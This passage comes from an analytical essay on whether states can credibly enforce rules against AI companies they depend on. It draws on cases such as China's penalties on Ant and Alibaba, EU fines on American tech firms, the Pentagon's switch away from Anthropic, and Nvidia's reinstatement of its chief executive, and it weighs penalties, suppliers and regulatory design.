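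Copying the weights does not give the company anywhere to run them, though. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, by the Carnegie Endowment's figures. Much of the rest is not beyond American reach either. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of them by value, and 56% by value among those with a reported AI use. International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. An American AI firm that fled its government would therefore find that many of its possible landlords answered to the same government. (The figures stop in 2024 and are approximate, since more than half of the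 projects had no identifiable operator.)

The American government's leverage over American AI firms therefore comes more from the shortage of other places they could go than from any particular plant. Few other governments have this advantage.

### What China did to Ant Group and Alibaba

China is the clearest example of a state acting against technology companies its economy relied on. Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment service used across the country, and its affiliate Alibaba ran the largest online marketplaces. Jack Ma founded both companies.

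In November 2020, days after Ma had criticised financial regulators in a speech, the authorities suspended Ant's planned sale of shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai. The sale would have raised $34.5 billion, more than any earlier listing in the world, Walsh (2021) reported in the business publication Caixin. In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.79 billion) for making merchants deal with it exclusively. The fine equalled 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021). In July 2023, the authorities fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan, or $984 million (Fortune, 2023). The next day, Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at $78.5 billion, compared with $280 billion at the time of the abandoned listing (Fortune, 2023).

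These penalties left the services running. People could still pay with Alipay the day after the authorities stopped the listing. The penalties hurt Ma, other shareholders and the companies' plans for growth, much as a government's refusal of permits for new data centres would hurt an AI firm's shareholders and its plans for growth.

The fines were also a small part of what the companies lost. Alibaba's shares fell by about a quarter between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a report carried by China Digital Times, and rose by as much as 9% when trading resumed after the fine. Investors seem to have been relieved to know the amount. Until then, they could not tell where the campaign would end, and this uncertainty probably frightened them more than a fine of 4% of sales.

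But the campaign was expensive for China as well, wiping more than $1 trillion off the market value of technology firms. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar interviewed in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…*, saw few if any benefits and thought the campaign had damaged investors' confidence and entrenched the dominant companies. By 2023, Beijing wanted private business to help with a weak recovery from the pandemic, rising youth unemployment and tensions with the United States, problems that the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada linked to a more supportive policy. The government had acted against the firms despite depending on them, but that dependence seems to have helped limit how long the campaign lasted.

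Beijing kept its power over firms when it eased enforcement. Chen's *'Not a crackdown'* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators had again begun to summon companies, open prominent investigations and name offenders in public. The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) adds that the travel company Trip.com had just been fined 5.2 billion yuan and that an Alibaba subsidiary was under investigation in September. In an interview in The Strategist, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes repeated cycles of easing and tightening. But she thinks regulators have gone easy on AI, the industry of most interest here, to give Chinese firms an advantage over foreign ones.

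Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command of China's technology firms, and regards their stable relationship as an advantage in the AI race. "Stable" is hard to square with a campaign that stopped the world's largest listing at the last moment. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, attributes such swings to a system in which a few leaders hold most of the power and often lack information, while the firms are pliant. Those conditions make threats credible, but they also let officials punish a company for its founder's speech. A government that must persuade an independent court would find it harder to do either. (The American measures against Anthropic in 2026 suggest that democracies can also act abruptly against important firms.)

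### Threats too drastic to believe

Sceptics might reply that cutting off a major AI firm's electricity would harm the state so badly that nobody would expect the state to do it. They are right about a complete break. In the bargaining example, the government would lose 30 of its 60 by ending the relationship, and real officials would also face angry voters and frightened investors.

However, a government can have bargaining power even if no one expects a complete break. Most quarrels consist of delays. A government can postpone a licence for three months, leave a firm out of the next tender or approve one data centre instead of two, and it can stop when the firm complies. Each step does the public little harm. The firm also has to consider that the next step might be worse, and the fall in Alibaba's share price suggests how much that worry can cost.

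Small steps can also fail, because a rich firm may wait them out. They work best against a company that is growing fast, needs new chips and power every year, and has rivals ready to take its place in the queue. If all the leading firms faced the same delay, none would fall behind the others, and much of the pressure would disappear.

### Mutual forbearance

More troublingly, two sides that need each other may both keep quiet. The Nash bargain accounts only for the two parties' own gains. Suppose that an unlawful practice, such as using people's medical records without permission, adds 6 to the value of the relationship and does 10 of harm to people outside it. If the officials ignore that harm, the relationship is now worth 106, and the government gets 63 and the firm 43. Each gains 3 if nobody enforces the law, even though society as a whole loses 4. The government in this example has plenty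 of bargaining power, but uses it to get a better deal for itself.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI firms that sell "sovereign AI" to governments with Western oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as a partner in building the Saudi nation, and its historians produced accounts that helped the monarchy claim more land. The king gained territory, the company gained access to oil, and neither had much reason to hold the other to account.

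Singh and Reuel describe a similar exchange between the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its government. DeepSeek censors discussion of topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, as Chinese rules require, and reports indicate that public bodies have built its models into government services and mass surveillance. DeepSeek's compliance with the law strengthens the state but does not help a citizen whom both have wronged. If safety depends on punishing people who give an obedient AI unlawful orders, the state cannot be relied on to provide it when the state and the firm give those orders together.

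The usual answer is that enforcement should not be left to the officials who buy the service. The New York Times did not need a minister's approval to sue OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles. Competitors can complain too, and Chinese officials used evidence from rival platforms in the Alibaba case. Independent prosecutors and regulators have less to gain from the relationship than a ministry does. This is a good answer where courts are independent, but it gives up part of the original argument. The firm's need for the state explains why the state could win a dispute, but the reason to start one has to come from outsiders.

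### States that buy from abroad

The argument is strongest for a firm's home state. A country that only buys AI services from abroad does not control the company's headquarters, most of its staff or its main data centres. Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. Hosting a data centre may give a state less leverage than it expects. Yew and colleagues recall that new contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal control, but that without the capacity to scrutinise the companies' operations, those countries could exercise little more than "token authority". Countries that host AI data centres may be in an even weaker position, because an AI company can choose among many sites, whereas oil companies had to go where the oil was.

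A buyer has to worry about foreign states as well as foreign firms. In "Weaponized Interdependence", Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks give some states lasting power over others. Money, goods and data tend to flow through a few hubs, since each new user has a reason to join the network that everyone else already uses. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

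Farrell and Newman were answering scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected interdependence to leave both sides vulnerable and the imbalances between them to shrink. They argue that hubs reinforce themselves and the imbalance lasts. To exploit a hub, however, a state also needs laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could monitor banks' international messages and exclude a country from the messaging system. The United States could also monitor internet traffic, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that companies cut another country off.

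A country that relies on American AI models also depends on American policy. If the American government can order a company to stop serving foreigners, the country could lose the service even if it had no dispute with the company. The company may also ask its government for help. Eden and colleagues mention a Canadian precedent in which foreign oil companies defeated the National Energy Program by enlisting the American government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling investments.

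Buyers have some bargaining power. Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a hub from market power, which comes from having many customers whom a foreign company wants to reach. A government with a large market can fine a company and expect it to pay, because leaving would cost the company more. Russia went further in 2022 and banned Facebook and Instagram, but it did so to control what Russians could read about the war in Ukraine, a motive few democracies would want to copy. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that even a country or bloc with a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could do real damage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

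### The European Union and American firms

The European Union is the best test of what a foreign buyer can do, since it has a very large market and relies heavily on American technology. Its laws also allow large fines, up to 6% of a company's annual turnover under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and up to 10% under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms.

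The European Commission used these powers in 2025 despite Europe's dependence on American technology. In April it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion under older competition law for favouring its own advertising services, and in December it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. None of these cases was about an AI model, but Google, Meta and Musk also own leading AI developers.

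The fines were small for the largest companies. Apple's and Meta's were each less than 0.2% of their worldwide sales, and Google's was about 1%. Alibaba's 2021 fine was 4% of its sales in China. European officials may have thought small fines were proportionate to the offences, or they may have wanted to avoid a bigger quarrel. The figures alone are not enough to tell which.

The EU did have a quarrel with the American government to avoid. President Trump responded to Google's fine by threatening a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that might face restrictions if the EU continued to act against American firms. The same month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country.

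Such threats weaken the earlier conclusion that a government can still credibly fine a firm it depends on. In the model of enforcement, a fine cost the public 1 and was worth 3 to the government. If the fine also brought an even chance of tariffs costing 10, its expected cost would rise to 6 and the government would not impose it. The tariffs would hurt carmakers and their workers, who might never have used the fined company's products. A government that buys from a foreign firm can therefore lose even the sanctions that the firm's home state could still use. The Commission nevertheless fined X after the threats over Google, so it either doubted that the tariffs would come or thought that giving in would be worse.

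Europe's AI Act is more ambiguous evidence. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. American officials and companies had criticised the Act, but European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards firms needed to comply were not ready. The proposal also kept the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Those duties fall most directly on companies such as OpenAI and Google, so if the Commission had mainly been trying to placate Washington, it would have had good reason to relax them first.

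## The view that credible enforcement can be prepared in advance

Advocates of preparation accept that dependence can make a state's threats less credible, but they don't think a government has to stay dependent. A ministry with a single AI supplier can do little about its dependence in the week it discovers a breach, but two years earlier it could have hired a second supplier, written milder penalties into the contract, or left enforcement decisions to a regulator that uses none of the supplier's products.

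In the model of enforcement, the government punishes a firm only if the value of doing so, R, is at least as large as the loss to the public, L. A government can prepare by lowering L, by creating penalties that hurt the firm a lot but the public little, or by taking the decision away from the officials who would have to cope with the disruption.

### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known plan for combining mild and severe penalties is the enforcement pyramid. "The Benign Big Gun", a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), describes a regulator that begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then fines the firm, prosecutes it, suspends its licence and finally revokes it. Most cases end in the early steps, which is why the plan is drawn as a pyramid. The regulator eases off as soon as the firm cooperates, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

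Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to start with persuasion because punishment is expensive and because managers who want to obey the law resent being treated as crooks. Braithwaite had watched nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. But some managers exploit a regulator that only persuades, so the regulator also needs harsher measures to use when persuasion fails.

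A regulator whose only penalty is drastic can rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. The station's managers know this, so even a very strict law can result in little enforcement. Intermediate penalties give the regulator options it would use, and they make its next move harder to predict, which leaves it some room to bluff.

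If an AI firm's agents collected medical records unlawfully, the government might escalate from a fine to a ban on new government customers, then to the suspension of one product, and finally to a full suspension.

In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite argued that removing the top of the enforcement pyramid also makes persuasion less likely to work. If so, dependence does more damage than the model of enforcement suggested, because a firm that knows the regulator will never go beyond a fine has less reason to answer a warning letter. The evidence for this is thin. Braithwaite cites a study of 96 Australian regulators in which one group had enormous powers, such as stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. He acknowledged that the data could not show how well these agencies met their goals. They may have rarely used their powers because firms feared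 them, or because the agencies had given up.

Bupa, a British health-care company, shows how the pyramid can stall. The Conversation's *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* reports that 45 of its 72 Australian nursing homes failed health and safety standards, and that inspectors found a serious risk to residents in 22. The authorities sanctioned 13 homes by withholding funding and banning new residents, but media reports suggested that the management did not act. The article suggests that Bupa may have been too big to fail, or thought it was. Its homes cared for about 6,500 people, according to Michael West Media, an Australian news site, and the government had also given it a $3.4 billion contract to provide health services to the armed forces. The regulator used some of its intermediate penalties, but they may have been too small compared with Bupa's profits, and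 closing dozens of homes was hard to imagine.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) points out that the pyramid also does little for a regulator that cannot find breaches. This matters for AI firms, whose breaches are hard to detect.

### Several suppliers and tested fallbacks

The most direct way to lower L is to have another supplier ready. Suppose this reduces the public cost of suspending the first firm from 20 to 2. The government would now act, because R is 3, and the firm would obey. If the firm would otherwise have broken the rule twice a year, doing 2.5 of harm each time, the second supplier is worth up to 5 a year even if nobody ever calls on it. (A finance ministry may see only a bill for something idle.)

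The cost of this duplication depends on the number of suppliers. If two firms split the work equally and each must be able to take over from the other, the government needs twice the capacity it normally uses. With five firms, each needs only a quarter more capacity than it normally uses, because four of them would share the work of the fifth. But the ministry then has to connect, test and secure five systems, and each supplier loses some of the savings from scale.

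Contracts with several suppliers are not enough to make enforcement credible. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the department had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Yet its technology chief, Emil Michael, later said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). By September 2026, just over six months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal only at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said soldiers liked the new models, but in *The Pentagon Has a Big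 Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) thought it still unclear in October whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

Customers can switch providers faster if they can take their data and software connections with them. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells American agencies to pay attention to this when they buy AI. From 12 January 2027, the European Union bars cloud companies from charging customers for switching. But Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, notes that customers can still face internal migration costs, as well as data charges while they run two services in parallel. Two AI models may also respond differently to the same instructions, so a welfare office that switched models would have to test its procedures again.

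A ministry could find out how long that takes by running on the fallback for a day every few months. Such drills slow the work and will cause some mistakes, but they give officials their own estimate of L, instead of one from a supplier with an interest in exaggerating it. However, requiring a tested fallback before the government adopts any AI service would delay the benefits to the public.

### Public computing and limits on firms

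A government could also own some of the computers. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose a public cloud that would compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They warn that a planned American national research facility might instead buy much of its computing from those companies, which would strengthen them. A ministry could run a model with downloadable weights on public machines, although it would probably have to accept a less capable model than its usual supplier's.

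Toh and Mullins put more weight on data. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a military targeting platform developed with taxpayers' money, and licenses it to the armed forces. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain such systems, and they acknowledge that it would have to absorb inefficiencies and upfront costs.

The EU is finding it difficult to reduce its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. The European Commission has proposed a law to do so, but European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Chang (2026), in *EU's push for cloud sovereignty draws fragmentation warnings*, reports worries that the policy will split the market. Open Future, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), expects the law to change little because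 it treats dependence as a matter of information security. A country could therefore damage its diplomatic relations by pursuing independence and still remain largely dependent.

Other proposals restrict what a firm may own. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and would stop cloud companies from owning model or application businesses. Their precedent is a 1906 American law that barred railways from carrying goods in which they had a stake. They want such rules mainly to protect competition, but the rules could also help enforcement. If one company runs both a model and the cloud that hosts hospital records, freezing the whole company over an offence involving the model would endanger the hospitals. If the two had separate owners, a government could freeze the model company while the cloud company kept operating.

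Narechania and Sitaraman prefer a ban on ownership to a duty to treat all customers fairly because a ban is easier to enforce. A regulator can see whether a company owns a model developer, but it has to investigate whether the company gives that developer better prices. A ban may sacrifice savings from designing the layers together, though Narechania and Sitaraman expect more innovation overall.

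Governments could also cap each supplier's share of a ministry's AI work, perhaps at 40%. Ministries would then sometimes have to use the second-best model, and smaller firms could still make themselves hard to punish by all breaking the same rule.

### Penalties that spare the public

A suspension short enough for the government to impose may still be too weak to deter the firm. Suppose a full suspension would cause an indispensable firm to lose 10 and the public to lose 20, and the government will accept a public loss of up to 3. The government would then impose only 15% of that suspension, perhaps by making it shorter, and the firm would lose 1.5. With a 50% chance of detection, the firm's expected loss would be 0.75, so it would still break the rule to gain 2.

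What matters is how much the firm loses for each unit of public harm. If a penalty can grow or shrink in proportion, the government will impose it until the public cost reaches R, at which point the firm loses R × s/L. The firm obeys if p times that loss is greater than g, which means that

s/L > g / (p × R)

With g = 2, p = 0.5 and R = 3, the ratio of the firm's cost to the public's must exceed 1.33. The suspension's ratio is only 0.5, so it would not work at any length. A fine that costs the firm 6 and the public 1 has a ratio of 6, which is well above the threshold. Good preparation therefore means finding more penalties with a high ratio.

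A growth cap might be a credible penalty because, like refusing a permit for a data centre, it would hurt investors but leave current services running. The US Federal Reserve imposed a cap on Wells Fargo's assets in 2018. For an AI firm, a regulator could limit new customers or the computing power used to train new models. The harm to the public would grow over time, though, as existing users needed more computing power or better models.

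Withheld bonuses work more slowly. A law could make firms hold back part of executives' pay for five years and cancel it if a breach was discovered. This would suit offences that take years to discover, and it would not affect the service. But many AI executives are rich mainly because they own shares, so the law would have to cover shares as well. Some executives might also demand higher pay or move to a country without the rule.

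Individual liability threatens executives with fines or prison. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a regulator that cooperates with a company to prosecute one obstructive plant manager without charging the company itself. If an AI executive ordered agents to break the law, a deputy could run the firm during the trial. Obedient AI might make the case easier to prove, because a log of its instructions could show who gave the order. The firm could alter or delete its own logs, so the law would have to require a copy kept outside the firm. A junior employee might still take the blame. Some founders matter so much to investors that arresting them could do nearly as much damage as suspending the firm.

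An appointed outside monitor with the right to inspect the firm's records and report to a court would mainly raise the chance of detecting violations. Monitors are expensive, may leak trade secrets, and can grow friendly with the people they watch.

### Taking the decision away from dependent officials

A defence minister who relies on a model is poorly placed to decide whether to suspend it. An independent regulator with its own budget would feel less pressure to keep the model in use, although it would still have to consider any harm to the public from suspending it.

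Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a single government regulator would work well. Doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies whose incomes AI threatens could lobby it to slow the technology down. Congress might also underfund it, as Ball thinks it has done with the agency that enforces chip export controls. Ball proposes letting the government license several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

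Losing a certificate could be a credible penalty, since the firm would lose its legal protection while its service continued. But the plan also gives up some private lawsuits, which can go ahead even when officials are reluctant to act. A patient whose records a firm has misused has no reason to hold back because the army depends on that firm. Judges may hesitate to shut down a vital service, but they can award damages. Competitors are less reliable plaintiffs because, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out, an AI company may avoid suing a rival whose model, cloud or chips it uses. A regulator might still find allies outside government. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, describes a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which a regulator too weak to act alone brings in other organisations. For an AI firm, these could be insurers, business customers or consumer groups.

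Automatic penalties remove still more discretion. A contract could cut the firm's payments by 10% as soon as an auditor confirmed a breach. But a rule this rigid might impose the same cut for a late form as for a cover-up. People may also avoid imposing a penalty they think excessive by not finding a breach. Ayres and Braithwaite mention police officers who decline to arrest drunk drivers when prison is mandatory. An auditor might similarly soften a report if confirming a breach would disrupt a war.

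### Repeal, foreign rivals and unjust punishment

Legislators can cancel any of these arrangements when they begin to hurt. In 2008 Congress gave American telephone companies retroactive immunity from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance. Supporters argued that companies might otherwise refuse to help in future. The officials who depended on the companies had not controlled these private suits, but once Congress changed the law, courts dismissed dozens of them. Kydland and Prescott suggested making policy rules slow to change, for instance by letting new ones take effect only after two years. That would help against a sudden panic, but a legislature can usually repeal the delay too. Preparations that lower L are harder to undo quickly, since a second supplier that already works remains after the law changes.

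If an American regulator used a growth cap to stop a leading developer from training new models for a year, a Chinese competitor might overtake it. That would increase L, perhaps by more than any domestic disruption would. The danger is smaller if other domestic firms are about as good, or if the cap limits sales but not research. Where one firm is far ahead of its domestic rivals, a cap on training might be no more credible than a suspension.

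A government with several suppliers can more easily drop one that broke the law, but it can just as easily drop one that criticised a minister or refused an improper order. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of former officials asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its ruling in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. They said the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Independent courts and regulators offer some protection against such abuse, but spare suppliers and public data centres offer none. A state that makes punishment easier therefore has a greater need for hearings, published reasons and a right of appeal, even though these slow enforcement down.

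### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which evidence could help to answer.

| Question | Dependence empties threats | Firms need the state at least as much | Preparation makes threats credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| How deep does dependence run? | Too deep to replace a major supplier in time | Deep on both sides | As deep as earlier purchasing decisions made it |
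| Have governments punished firms they needed? | Mostly with penalties that left the firm's business intact | Yes, when leaders wanted to | Yes, where they had alternatives or suitable penalties |
| Does revenue buy leniency? | Yes, and more as the state's share grows | Less than it seems, since the firm needs the state to earn it | Less if enforcers do not depend on the money |
| Can the state take over a provider and keep it running? | Probably not without the firm's staff and updates | Yes, because the state has legal authority and force | Only with powers and plans made beforehand |
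| Does more capable AI change the answer? | Yes, by making substitutes worse | Not much while firms need chips, power and permits | Yes, by leaving less time to prepare |

If a ministry can change suppliers within two weeks, the other questions matter much less. Otherwise, a workable way to take over the supplier would matter most, because the state could remove the owners and managers while the service continued. Past punishments need careful interpretation, because a government that fined a bank may not have been willing to close it.

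## How much governments rely on AI firms now

In the autumn of 2026, AI was driving most of the growth in American business investment and much of the rise in share prices, which was raising California's tax revenue. Soldiers and civil servants were using AI at work. But most of the available figures measure reliance on the industry as a whole, which does little to protect a firm that breaks a rule unless its rivals are breaking it too. Reliance on a single firm matters more for enforcement but is harder to measure.

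### Economic growth

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose 37.4% and spending on software rose 9.6%. In November, statisticians revised economic growth up to 4.3%.

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. When an American company pays $100 million for servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract the same amount for imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton called AI's net contribution "more modest" for this reason. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn used revised figures and found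 that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, estimates that AI equipment imports subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from US GDP growth in the third quarter. If the investment contributed the same amount, AI made up roughly a third of the quarter's growth before imports were subtracted and almost none of it afterwards. This is approximate, because the two calculations may not cover exactly the same goods. The subtraction only cancels spending already counted in the investment figure, so Kommersant is wrong to conclude that AI investment is holding growth back.

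If AI investment stopped, the country's loss would lie between the two estimates, a third and near-zero. The third is too high, partly because AI projects compete with others for workers and materials. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points to businesses that cannot find construction workers and to falling investment in buildings other than data centres. Some of those projects would revive if the data centre boom ended, though not within weeks. The near-zero is too low because Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. It also leaves out consumer spending, which grew at a rate of 3.8%. Baker attributes much of that growth to people who felt richer because their shares had risen.

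Growth figures can also make an industry look larger than it is, since they measure only change. *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) cites an estimate that AI represents 3.6% of the American economy. All of these figures cover the industry as a whole, so they don't measure how much the economy depends on any one developer. If a court stopped one developer from expanding, another could buy the same chips and hire the same builders, and GDP would hardly change.

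### Share prices and debt

Since late 2022, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has doubled and the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 has risen by more than 150%. Seven large technology companies, most of them heavy investors in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500's value at the end of 2025. The chip designer Nvidia alone accounted for about 7%. At that weight, a 30% move in Nvidia's shares alone shifts the index by about 2%.

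The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most families would lose little directly in a crash. They could still lose jobs if the rich stopped spending.

A fall in share prices is also a poor measure of how much a sanction harms the public. Suppose a quarter of a firm's value comes from an unlawful way of collecting data. If a regulator stops the practice, the shares should fall by a quarter, but the public has lost nothing it was entitled to. Officials who watch the stock market may still count that fall as harm to the public.

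Debt could spread the damage further. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and made stress in one area more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. A penalty that crippled the developer would then reduce both the chipmaker's sales and the value of its investment, and worry lenders to either company.

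The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). But the figure covers one year's new bonds, not the companies' total debt. These borrowers also have other profitable businesses, so a fine on one of them would do its lenders little harm. Schiff points out that smaller infrastructure companies have borrowed more heavily, often against chips and the rent they expect from data centres. Suspending a large AI developer might therefore do the most financial harm to its data-centre landlords, which few voters have heard of.

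### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

The clearest sign that officials worry about a single firm came in November 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November amid reports of affairs, including one with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials suspected the executive of spying for China. Beijing denied this, and Megaspeed said its business was lawful. Eleven days later, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang under pressure from President Trump, whose allies had told him that Huang was "too big to fail" for the American economy (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026, *Too big to fail*). Nvidia's shares rose 30% when trading opened (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*).

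Although Huang's resignation was not a legal penalty, the government's role in reversing it resembled that of a prosecutor. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Vice President JD Vance helped the board obtain assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security and that he was not facing criminal charges. A governance expert quoted in Rogelberg's *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (2026) thought Huang's return became inevitable once the board no longer felt legally vulnerable.

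Such an assurance may simply have described the state of the investigations, but a prosecutor who later wanted to charge Huang would have to contradict the White House and risk another fall in the market. There is no proof, however, that a guilty person escaped punishment. A senior official told Curi and colleagues that the intelligence had never established that Huang knowingly broke American law. Several federal and congressional investigations of Nvidia or its dealings with China also continued after Huang's return.

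Trump said that Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia had averted a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). Schiff puts the sector's losses at $500 billion in the first six days of the scandal, and Ma reports that the main share indexes entered a correction, usually a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak, in the week before Huang's return. But Huang's absence was probably not the only cause. The Bank of England describes repeated swings since July in what investors expected AI companies to earn, and uncertainty about the pace of data centre construction.

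Trump had other motives too. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) mentions Trump's fear that a Chinese company would hire Huang, his loyalty to a donor and adviser, and his own Nvidia shares, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. So it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from economic dependence.

Nvidia's customers could keep using its chips while Huang was away. The government intervened because of what investors might do, and a second supplier would not have helped much with that. When the concern is share prices, relying on an industry can amount to relying on its largest firm, because trouble at that firm can lower the share prices of the others.

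### Tax revenue in California

California taxes its richest residents heavily, and many of them are paid in technology shares or have made money from such shares. State income tax collections grew at twice their historical rate over the last three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on its budget. The office thinks the boom looks like a speculative bubble.

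Under its main forecast, the state has a deficit of $2 billion at the end of the 2027–28 fiscal year. It also modelled a crash in which share prices peak at the end of 2026 and fall throughout 2027. Annual deficits would then exceed $30 billion, more than a tenth of the state's annual general fund spending, and its reserves and borrowing would not cover them. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, puts these deficits at $35 billion a year by 2028–29.

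The difference between the two deficits does not measure California's dependence on AI. The main forecast also has much larger deficits after 2027–28, because the state has committed to more spending than its revenue supports. *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits* (Webster, 2026) reported in May that money from AI-related companies was hiding this gap.

The estimates also concern a stock market crash, which punishing one company would rarely cause. California would lose little if an offender's customers moved to another California company, but more if they moved to one in Texas or China.

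California's attorney general subpoenaed Nvidia in November, during the same slide in share prices that worried the budget office. This suggests that dependence on the stock market has not stopped the state from investigating its most valuable companies. A subpoena disrupts very little, though, so it is weak evidence of whether the state would impose a more damaging sanction.

The federal government relies less on company profits now than it does in the 80,000 Hours scenario for 2032. Corporate income tax from all industries brought in about 9% of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, and AI firms paid only part of that. Some of the best-known AI developers were still losing money. Federal income tax on shares and salaries adds to the total, but that also comes from the whole industry and its investors.

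### Defence and public services

Government reliance on particular firms is clearest when governments use a firm's product every day. The table gives examples from the United States and Britain. The British arrangements date from 2023 to 2025.

| Service | Supplier | Main use | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's unclassified AI portal | Google, OpenAI and xAI | Research and office work | Three models on the same portal |
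| Maven Smart System, United States | Palantir | Military targeting | The government would have to build or buy another platform |
| Chatbots for American civilian agencies | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others | Drafting, research and programming | Several similar products |
| Humphrey, a set of tools for British civil servants | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Summarising meetings and replies to public consultations | Several models, bought through cloud contracts |
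| Federated Data Platform, England's National Health Service | A group led by Palantir | Managing waiting lists and operating theatres | Hospitals would need older systems or a new platform |

In these examples, governments have more alternatives for language models than for the platforms that store data and connect it to daily work. A civil servant can use either Gemini or ChatGPT to summarise a meeting and may not notice the difference. A hospital that has reorganised its operating schedule around a data platform would find it much harder to switch. Palantir also supplies Britain's Ministry of Defence, so suspending the company over an offence in one contract could affect both hospitals and soldiers.

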